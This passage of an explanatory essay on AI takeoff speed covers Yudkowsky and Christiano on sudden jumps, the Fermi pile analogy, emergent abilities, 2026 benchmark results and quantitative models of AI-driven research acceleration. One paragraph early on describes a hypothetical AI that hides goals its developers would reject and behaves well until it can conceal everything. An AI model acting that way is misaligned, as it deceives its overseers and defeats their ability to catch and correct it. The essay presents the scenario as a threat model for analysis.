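His main example of a threshold is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano's best answer is that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build rockets, and a trait that isn't being optimized can change abruptly. The AI Impacts data support Christiano to some extent. Measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, had 73 jumps in 16 trends. Measures closer to what a product is for, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, had only two jumps in six trends, neither of them large, though six trends is a small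 sample.

The comparison with brains has another weakness. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That is about five fourfold increases, each comparable to the difference in size between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's. The models became much more capable, but none of these increases produced a gap in ability like the one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that something else may be missing, such as long-term memory, and that abilities could combine once developers supply it.

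Yudkowsky has a better reply to Christiano, which is that an AI system's behaviour could change suddenly even if its ability to deceive rose smoothly. If a system had goals that its developers would reject but could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing, it would have good reason to behave well, because they would catch it if it didn't. Once it could hide everything, it would have reason to act on those goals. Its good behaviour until then would look like evidence of safety. Christiano's argument about profits does not address this case, because a system that behaved well until then would still sell well.

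Revenue provides a partial test of the original disagreement. In 2023 a defender of the gradual view supposed that, if the sudden view were true, general AI systems might earn anything between $10 million and $10 trillion a year before the takeoff, with each of the six tenfold ranges equally likely. If revenue passes $1 billion without a takeoff, that rules out two of the six ranges and favours the gradual view by 3 to 2; if it passes $100 billion, that rules out four and favours the gradual view by 3 to 1. The combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic has since passed $100 billion. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic's rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026).

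The calculation depends on the assumed range, and people who expect a sudden takeoff don't have to accept it. They can say that today's systems will level off when they are about as important as the internet, and that AGI will come from something else. But they should say in advance what that level is, because otherwise no amount of revenue could count as evidence against their view.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less about the speed of takeoff than about sudden jumps. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. A later comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, puts it at 40 to 50 per cent, with speed measured by economic output, and puts the chance of the most abrupt scenarios below 10 per cent.

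### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky's other favourite example of a threshold comes from nuclear physics, and it is a harder case for Christiano because no useful halfway stage is physically possible. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the methods he knew. Physicists then split atoms by firing particles at them, which used far more energy than it released, and steadily improving those methods would not have changed that.

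Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of another mechanism. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each split atom could split more, and the reaction would sustain itself. He did not know which element might do this. It turned out to be uranium, which chemists in Berlin split in December 1938. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was still 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Three years later Fermi oversaw the first one, in a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago.

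By then he could predict when it would start. The important quantity is the multiplication factor, k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. If k is below 1, every neutron from an outside source produces a family that dies out, with a total size of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

The total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. When k reaches 1, the total has no limit. Individual neutrons behave the same way below and above this threshold, and k itself rises smoothly through 1 as workers add uranium.

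Suppose that a pile yields 5 neutrons per source neutron after 40 layers and 10 after 48. A physicist plots 1 divided by the count, which equals 1 − k. This has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, so it should reach zero at layer 56, where the reaction begins to sustain itself. Someone who extends the counts themselves in a straight line expects only 15 at layer 56 and sees no cause for concern.

These figures are invented and simplified, but Fermi's team used the same principle. They measured the neutrons as they built the pile, and predicted from the measurements that it could sustain a chain reaction at about the 56th layer. They laid the 57th on the evening of 1 December 1942 with the control rods in place, and started the reaction the next day by pulling the last rod out in steps. They knew the reaction would grow slowly enough to control, because a small share of the neutrons from uranium appear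 only after a delay of seconds.

The pile shows that people can foresee a sudden outcome if they understand the mechanism and measure the right quantity, though that foresight may be unevenly shared. Szilard recognised the possibility of a chain reaction nine years ahead but could not give a date. Fermi's team could predict the layer at which the pile would become critical, but they worked in secret, and most of the world learned about nuclear energy from the headlines about Hiroshima. AI researchers are closer to Szilard's position than to Fermi's. Their nearest equivalent to k is the returns to research effort, which would determine whether fully automated research accelerates itself, and they have only rough estimates of it.

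### Emergent abilities

A similar dispute about the right quantity to measure arose over language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. In one of the paper's examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then scores rose steeply. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, tests on smaller models would give no warning.

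Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps usually came from how answers were scored. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the reported jumps appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came to the correct one, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement.

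The effect follows from arithmetic. If a task requires ten correct steps and the errors are independent, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

Between the second row and the last, accuracy per step rises by nine percentage points. For a company that needs the 100-step task, the system goes from useless to succeeding more than a third of the time. A tester who measures accuracy on single steps can predict this change, at least roughly. The table is only a guide, because real errors are not independent and a model that checks its own work can recover from some of them.

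Schaeffer and colleagues therefore weakened the claim that abilities appear without any underlying trend, but the jumps in usefulness are still real. A bank transfer that needs ten correct steps fails if only nine are right. They also found their smooth curves after the fact, when everybody knew which ability to examine, whereas a forecaster has to choose the task and break it into steps beforehand.

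### A leap on one test in 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether an AI system can work out what to do in small, unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation later reported scores of 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Astra also scored 99.9 per cent that day when it was connected to the games through different software, which included features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the comparable figure.

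General ability did not jump in the same way. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the index score of OpenAI's best model rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch gives as the trend since September 2024.

Both results can be right, because a benchmark covers only a limited range of difficulty. If a test's easiest question required an index of 155 and its hardest required 165, AI improving by 14 points a year would go from failing every question to answering all of them in under nine months. If the questions were spread from 100 to 200, that would take about seven years. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore compatible with steady progress and doesn't by itself indicate a takeoff.

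The earlier results even gave some warning, since a straight line through those for March and July gives about 40 per cent for early September, which is too low but far from zero. The index cannot replace such tests. A forecaster could have used it to predict roughly how capable the next model would be overall, but not that the model would be so much better at unfamiliar games, and a health ministry worried about biological weapons needs that kind of detail about specific abilities. The index's slope can also change. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before.

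### Why there may be no fire alarm

Even a clear sign may not persuade people to act together. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Each student looked to the others for a sign of danger and saw people who seemed calm.

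Yudkowsky argues that no event before AGI will serve as a fire alarm for it. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under the door, since most alarms are false, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. AI achievements don't have this effect because each one also reveals something about the task. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mainly that a computer could play chess well without much general intelligence, and a sceptic can say the same about any later milestone. Progress also depends on the people who know most, so everyone outside the leading project may believe that AGI is decades away when it is close.

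The reaction to GPT-6 Astra fits Yudkowsky's prediction. OpenAI announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", while the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (The Next Web, 2026) attributed the near-perfect score to the connecting software. Yudkowsky's point about embarrassment has held up less well. Hinton, Bengio and employees of the leading companies signed the warning by Chan and colleagues while its authors still disagreed about much of the evidence. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he expected people to become bolder as the signs grew more blatant, though only very near the end.

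A reader's comment under the essay suggests a better answer. People leave a building when the alarm sounds partly because they practised doing so at school. A somewhat arbitrary AI milestone could work in the same way if governments and companies agreed on it beforehand and rehearsed the response. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a trigger for this purpose. Sceptics could still dispute what the milestone showed about AI, but they would already have agreed how to respond.

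## How AI research that improves AI could speed itself up

A rehearsed response is useful only if there is time to carry it out, which depends on how quickly AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement. Chan and colleagues describe this process as a loop. Once AI systems can do research, a company can enlarge its research workforce by running more copies of them. The larger workforce improves the software faster, and the improved software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones.

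The AI research workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text about as long as a short word) a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that is a researcher's daily output, 10 trillion tokens is the daily output of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power than today's systems, and it counts all of OpenAI's capacity, most of which presumably serves customers.

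Suppose the software then improves until each AI researcher needs half as much computing power. The same chips can now run 40 million researchers instead of 20 million. But the easiest improvements have already been made, so the next halving is harder to achieve. Progress speeds up only if 40 million researchers achieve it sooner than 20 million achieved the last one.

### Three loops with different delays

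AI could improve more than software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, adds a feedback loop through chip technology, in which AI designs better chips, and one through chip production, in which AI and robots build more of them. The table gives the paper's estimates, which it describes as very rough and which leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

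| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone would keep accelerating | Room for improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

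The software loop is the fastest but also the most likely to fade. If it does, the other two could still sustain the acceleration. Forethought puts the chance of continuing acceleration at 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent for all three loops. It expects companies to automate the loops in the order shown in the table, because software research is entirely digital and takes place inside the AI companies, whereas much chipmaking knowledge passes from master to apprentice in other firms.

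An AI acceleration that needed new chip factories would give years of visible notice, because nobody can build a factory quickly or in secret. One that needed only software could run for months on chips that a company already owns.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a further loop in its model, which runs through revenue. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. This is already happening, but it is slower than the software loop because making chips takes time.

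### The standard model

Most mathematical models of the software loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is software efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A increases.

The exponent λ measures how much faster progress gets when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, a company needs four times as many to go twice as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. The other exponent, β, measures how much harder further improvements become as the easy ones are used up, which he calls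 the fishing-out effect. If β is 0, the next 10 per cent improvement is no harder than the last. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve.

With human researchers, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation changes this, because labour then depends on the software itself. If C is the amount of computing that a company devotes to running AI researchers, then L = CA, and twice the efficiency gives twice the labour. Putting CA in place of L gives

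dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β) = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β.

If the company buys no more chips, k is constant and the growth exponent p determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p−1). When p is 1, the growth rate stays the same and efficiency grows exponentially. Each doubling raises the growth rate by 31 per cent when p is 1.39 and lowers it by 19 per cent when p is 0.7.

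Researchers often combine λ and β into another number, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. It is above 1 exactly when p is above 1, so either can show whether fully automated research would accelerate. But r and p can differ in size, because p = 1 + β(r − 1). If r is 1.5 and β is 1, p is also 1.5, but if β is 0.4, p is only 1.2. The two are easy to confuse because Ord writes the exponent p as r, whereas Chan and colleagues use r for λ/β.

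Ord points out that the model only describes AI researchers becoming cheaper and therefore more numerous, which he would call a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He regards the model as something like a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that no number of mediocre researchers can replace a single genius.

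### How quickly the pace would rise

The pace of progress in this model is the growth rate of A, which equals kA^(p−1). If G stands for the pace, calculus gives dG/dt = (p − 1)G², and it follows that 1/G falls in a straight line, by p − 1 every year. Plotting 1 divided by the neutron count makes a nuclear pile predictable in the same way. If the pace starts at g, it reaches m times its starting value after

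(1 − 1/m) / ((p − 1)g) years.

If software efficiency triples every year, g is about 1.1. The table shows how long the pace then takes to double and to increase tenfold for two values of p. The last row instead uses the central estimates of Chan and colleagues, who put the current pace higher, with efficiency doubling every four and a half months.

| p | Starting growth rate g | Pace doubles after | Pace reaches tenfold after | Efficiency gain by then |
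|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 years | 4.1 years | 100,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 years | 1.6 years | 100-fold |
| 1.39 | 1.85 | 0.7 years | 1.2 years | 370-fold |

The first two rows could both have an r of 1.5, with β at 0.4 in one and 1 in the other. So even if we knew r exactly, we could tell whether progress accelerates but not how soon.

In every row, more than half the time passes before the pace has doubled. With p at 1.2, the pace would double over 2.3 years and then increase another fivefold in the next 1.8 years. A government that expected the second doubling to take about as long as the first would underestimate the speedup.

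The last column shows why the distance to physical limits affects speed as well as total progress. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software progress slows after roughly a thousandfold gain. In that scenario, the pace would peak at about 4 times its starting value if p is 1.2, and at about 32 times if p is 1.5.

### Where the estimates of r come from

If progress has been steady for years, research effort must have grown just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. In that case, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r is 1.5.

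*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) examines historical data of this kind. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent credible intervals, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten if the model is right, are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The data for two of the three subfields are therefore compatible with a loop that fades. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and they recommend targeted experiments to improve it.

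The intervals also don't account for errors in the approach. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. This misses contributions from neighbouring fields, which distorts r if those fields grew at a different rate. Computing power was also growing rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements reach their full benefit only with very large amounts of it. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have come from the additional chips, in which case r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. But most estimates also exclude improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, such as better ways of using tools, and including these could raise r.

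To get from r to a date, Chan and colleagues averaged the estimates for the three subfields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. p and r are both 1.39, but only because β happens to be close to 1. They assumed that the first doubling of efficiency after full automation would take four and a half months, as it does now, and that each later doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. The pace then passes ten times its starting value within nine doublings, which take 17 months. The formula above gives 15 months, mainly because in it the pace also rises during the first doubling.

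The average λ of 1.40 looks too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but λ should be at most 1 if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The most likely explanation is that something else, probably computing power, was growing alongside the number of researchers. If λ is really 1 and r is still 1.39, p falls to 1.28 and the 15 months become 21.

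The starting pace is no better established. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that software efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models, 2.5-fold for the initial training of the largest models, and tenfold for the whole development process. With p at 1.39, the pace takes 30 months to increase tenfold if efficiency starts out growing 2.5-fold a year, and 12 months if it starts out growing tenfold a year. This difference is modest compared with the uncertainty about r, because if r is below 1, the software loop alone never increases the pace tenfold.

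Other researchers have reached similar conclusions from much of the same evidence. Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later put r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, they give about a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. They call their model "extremely basic" and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

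### A burst of progress from a weak loop

A probability of 60 per cent is consistent with Forethought giving the software loop only an even chance of continuing to accelerate, because a loop can produce a burst of progress even if it is too weak to sustain it. When AI takes over research, the amount of research labour rises sharply. If r is below 1, progress then slows from this higher pace, but the slowdown can take years.

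Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so r is 0.7, and software efficiency has been tripling every year. Full automation gives the company about 27 times as much research labour as before. This is a cautious estimate if the company has been employing thousands of people and can now run millions of AI researchers. With λ at 0.7, the extra labour makes progress ten times as fast. From then on, 1/G rises by 0.3 a year, so progress slows.

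| Time since full automation | Progress made, in years at the old pace | Current pace compared with the old one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.9 | 3.8 times |
| 1 year | 4.4 | 2.3 times |
| 2.7 years | 7.0 | The same |

This loop weakens from the first day, yet it produces nearly three years of progress in six months, which would count as a fast takeoff. A stronger loop, with p at 1.39, that started at the old pace without the initial jump would produce only 1.3 years of progress in its first year.

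In the short run, the size of the initial jump can matter more than r. Chan and colleagues' 17-month figure doesn't include a jump, because their calculation starts from today's pace. Real automation will probably be less abrupt than in the example, because companies will hand over research task by task and get part of the speed-up before AI takes over the last task. The jump would also be smaller if research needed more chips for experiments as well as more labour. But someone who is confident that r is below 1 still can't rule out a fast takeoff.

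### Why the loop's duration matters

When p is above 1, efficiency in the standard model becomes infinite in a finite time. This happens because 1/G falls in a straight line until it reaches zero, when the growth rate also becomes infinite. With p at 1.2 and efficiency tripling every year at first, this takes four and a half years. On a graph, the efficiency curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. Nobody expects infinite efficiency, but the asymptote has encouraged the idea that an accelerating loop would naturally lead to runaway growth.

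Ord traces the asymptote to an assumption that improvements feed back instantly. In reality, a better AI system has to help design its successor, which then needs training and testing before it can contribute. Ord calls the time one round takes the "generation time".

He illustrates its importance with a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so they need only one year for the second. The third takes six months. The total time is

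2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years,

and within those four years the computers go through infinitely many doublings. But the twentieth doubling would have to take two minutes, including the time to design and manufacture the new chips.

If no round can take less than three months, the first four doublings still take 3.75 years, but each later one takes three months. After four years the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. From then on their speed grows exponentially, increasing 16-fold every year.

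Ord proves a general version of the result. Efficiency can reach infinity at a finite date only if it increases without limit from round to round and the durations of all the rounds add up to a finite total. For the total to be finite, the duration of each round must approach zero fast enough. If the tenth round takes a tenth of a year, the hundredth a hundredth of a year and so on, the total is infinite and there is no asymptote, however much each round achieves. If the rounds shorten slightly faster than that, there can be an asymptote even when each round adds less than the one before.

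Eth and Davidson note that past software improvements made training runs and experiments more efficient, and suggest that further improvements could keep shortening them. Ord accepts that research could reduce most generation times substantially, but he thinks each would reach a minimum. The rounds that take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that connects it to its tools, change so little of the whole system that they would soon stop helping.

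A minimum generation time slows the acceleration long before the pace approaches infinity. Under the central figures of Chan and colleagues, the pace, counted in doublings per year, increases tenfold in 15 months. If improved software can join the research only once every three months, the same increase takes about two and a half years. Shorter rounds, for example from fine-tuning a model without retraining it, would reduce that time.

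Ord therefore expects an explosion to go through phases. As AI takes over from people, the rounds become shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth continues at a high but steady rate until the software approaches some limit and levels off. He also warns that the lack of an asymptote shouldn't reassure us, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress.

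His result does mean that no measurement over a limited period can show whether an asymptote lies ahead. Suppose that some measure of AI ability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after that. Continuing this pattern increases the growth rate tenfold in nine months but never produces an asymptote. Such an increase would be just as disruptive with or without an asymptote, so people who want warning of a fast takeoff don't need to know whether one lies ahead.

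### A reproduction number for AI research

The standard model assumes complete automation, but the loop already operates while people do much of the work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the strength of the loop at any stage by a recursive reproduction number, which plays the same part as the multiplication factor k in a nuclear pile. It is

R = χa/σ.

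The numerator is the strength of the feedback, where a measures how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity and χ is the fraction of this gain that reaches the next system after testing, integration and training. The denominator, σ, measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round if R is above 1, and its effects die away if R is below 1. In the standard model with full automation, a equals λ, χ equals 1 and σ equals β, so R is the same as r.

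A company can therefore increase R without making its AI more intelligent. If people take months to check the results of AI research and discard most of them, χ is low, and a better checking process would raise it. Hiring more researchers speeds up progress without changing R, at least in Burtsev's basic model, so the speed of progress alone isn't a reliable sign of whether R has passed 1.

The delay limits how fast gains can grow. If R is 1.39 and improvements take six months to feed back, Burtsev's equations imply that a small extra gain takes at least about a year to double, however much effort a company puts into research. Doubling takes much longer when R is just above the threshold, so a loop that has just become self-amplifying would be very hard to recognise from the pace of progress alone.

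Burtsev simulated several cases that differ only in the strength of the feedback. In all of them, the feedback delay is six months and research becomes harder as AI approaches a fixed ceiling. Without any feedback, his model reaches AGI after 24 years, a figure he chose to match surveys of experts, and superintelligence 72 years later.

| Feedback | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
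|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Weak, with R always below 1 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| R slightly above 1 for a time | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Stronger | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, and nobody has measured a or χ, so the dates are not forecasts. Comparing the columns is more useful. Going from no feedback to the strongest feedback cuts the time to AGI by a factor of about five, but it cuts the time from AGI to superintelligence by a factor of 160. In this model, a forecast that is moderately wrong about when AGI arrives can be hugely wrong about how quickly superintelligence follows.

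Companies also learn from each other, so the loop can be stronger across an industry than inside any one firm. Suppose two companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which an observer with data from only one company would miss.

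### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to estimate whether the loop is already self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their estimate, which they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, has three parts.

Software efficiency has been tripling every year, and the number of researchers and the amount of computing for experiments have grown at roughly the same rate. They therefore take r, the returns to research, to be 1, meaning that doubling these inputs doubles efficiency. From past models, they estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort, so each point would have to raise research effort by roughly 15 per cent.

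There is little evidence on that last part. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was not clear that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey for the documentation of Claude Mythos Preview, another recent model, Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold increase.

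Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and faster engineering doesn't shorten the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. But the average over 16 points may understate the effect of the newest models, since the benefit per point appears to be increasing.

The threshold depends on r, which is uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as the highest estimate the paper cites suggests, while research effort only triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. On the same survey figure, the loop would already be self-sustaining. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise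 the threshold. In a note for METR, two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Crossing the threshold might speed up only some of AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow abilities, so AI could become superhuman at optimising code and at other tasks where a computer can check the answer, while improving much more slowly at work with little training data. The acceleration might also stop early. If the loop improves only some parts of the training process, the other parts eventually determine the total cost, and further gains make little difference.

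A feedback loop can speed up progress considerably even if its reproduction number, R, is below 1. On the survey figures, each doubling of software efficiency adds 0.56 of a doubling to research effort, so R is 0.56 if r is 1. If companies keep adding people and chips at a steady rate, the feedback multiplies the long-run growth rate of software efficiency by 1/(1 − R). The growth rate is then 2.3 times what it would be without feedback if R is 0.56, and ten times if R is 0.9. In both cases, progress would still slow down if the companies stopped adding people and chips.

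## What could slow the feedback

The standard model of the software loop leaves out almost every input to research except researchers. A company that automates its research may gain millions of workers, but it doesn't gain chips, data or time. Any of these could become a bottleneck, meaning an input or task that limits total progress however fast everything else becomes. So could a part of the research that AI still can't do.

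### Compute for experiments

To find out whether an idea works, AI researchers usually train models with and without it, which ties up chips. After full automation, a company would have far more researchers proposing ideas but no more chips for testing them. How much this matters depends on whether thought can replace experiments. A larger team might design each test more carefully and discard weak ideas beforehand, in which case labour and compute are substitutes. If every idea has to go through a test that uses a lot of compute, they are complements, and most of the extra researchers would be waiting for chips.

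Economists often describe such cases with the constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is computing for experiments, L is research labour, γ is the weight of computing and σ is the elasticity of substitution (unrelated to the σ in Burtsev's formula). If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more computing per researcher. Computing and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the function becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

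The table shows how much research effort grows if a company adds labour but no chips, with γ at one half.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
| 0.893 | 7 times | 30 times | 325 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for the software loop. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must be higher, because only labour's share of the work grows. In that case, with r at 1.39, the loop would accelerate only if γ were below 0.28. If σ is below 1, lasting acceleration requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible,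 since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, to measure how research computing per employee changed as the rental price of chips fell relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes.

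In another version of the estimate, the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, rather than computing power itself. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Each operation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as buyers do when they replace an expensive input with a cheaper one. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their scale became more expensive relative to wages. If companies spend a growing share of their budgets on something as it becomes more expensive,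 they probably can't do without it.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain its near-perfect fit. The first estimate is sensitive to how chip prices are calculated, and a different method lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.893.

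A σ of 0.893 would rule out an endless explosion, but the table shows that research effort could still grow 30-fold with 10,000 times the labour. For a fast takeoff, whether σ is below 1 matters less than whether it is close to 1 or close to zero.

Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed. Their main reply to the pessimistic estimate is that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments. If results from a model a thousandth of the full size carried over reliably, a company could run a thousand such tests with the chips needed for one full-sized experiment. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed reduction in the compute each experiment needs doesn't remove the bottleneck, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove it by themselves either, because they improve the largest training runs as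 much as they improve the experiments.

### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI does 90 of them a hundred times as fast. Those 90 hours shrink to 54 minutes, but the other 10 hours remain, so the project takes 10.9 hours and the overall gain is only about 9-fold. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the general rule, which computer designers call Amdahl's law, to scientific progress. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor S, the whole speeds up by

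1 / (1 − f + f/S).

If an AI does 90 per cent of the work a hundred times as fast as people, and people do the rest, the whole job goes 9.2 times as fast. Making the AI a thousand times as fast as people would raise this gain to only 9.9, while having the original AI do 99 per cent of the work would raise it to 50. Most of the benefit of automation therefore comes from automating the last few tasks.

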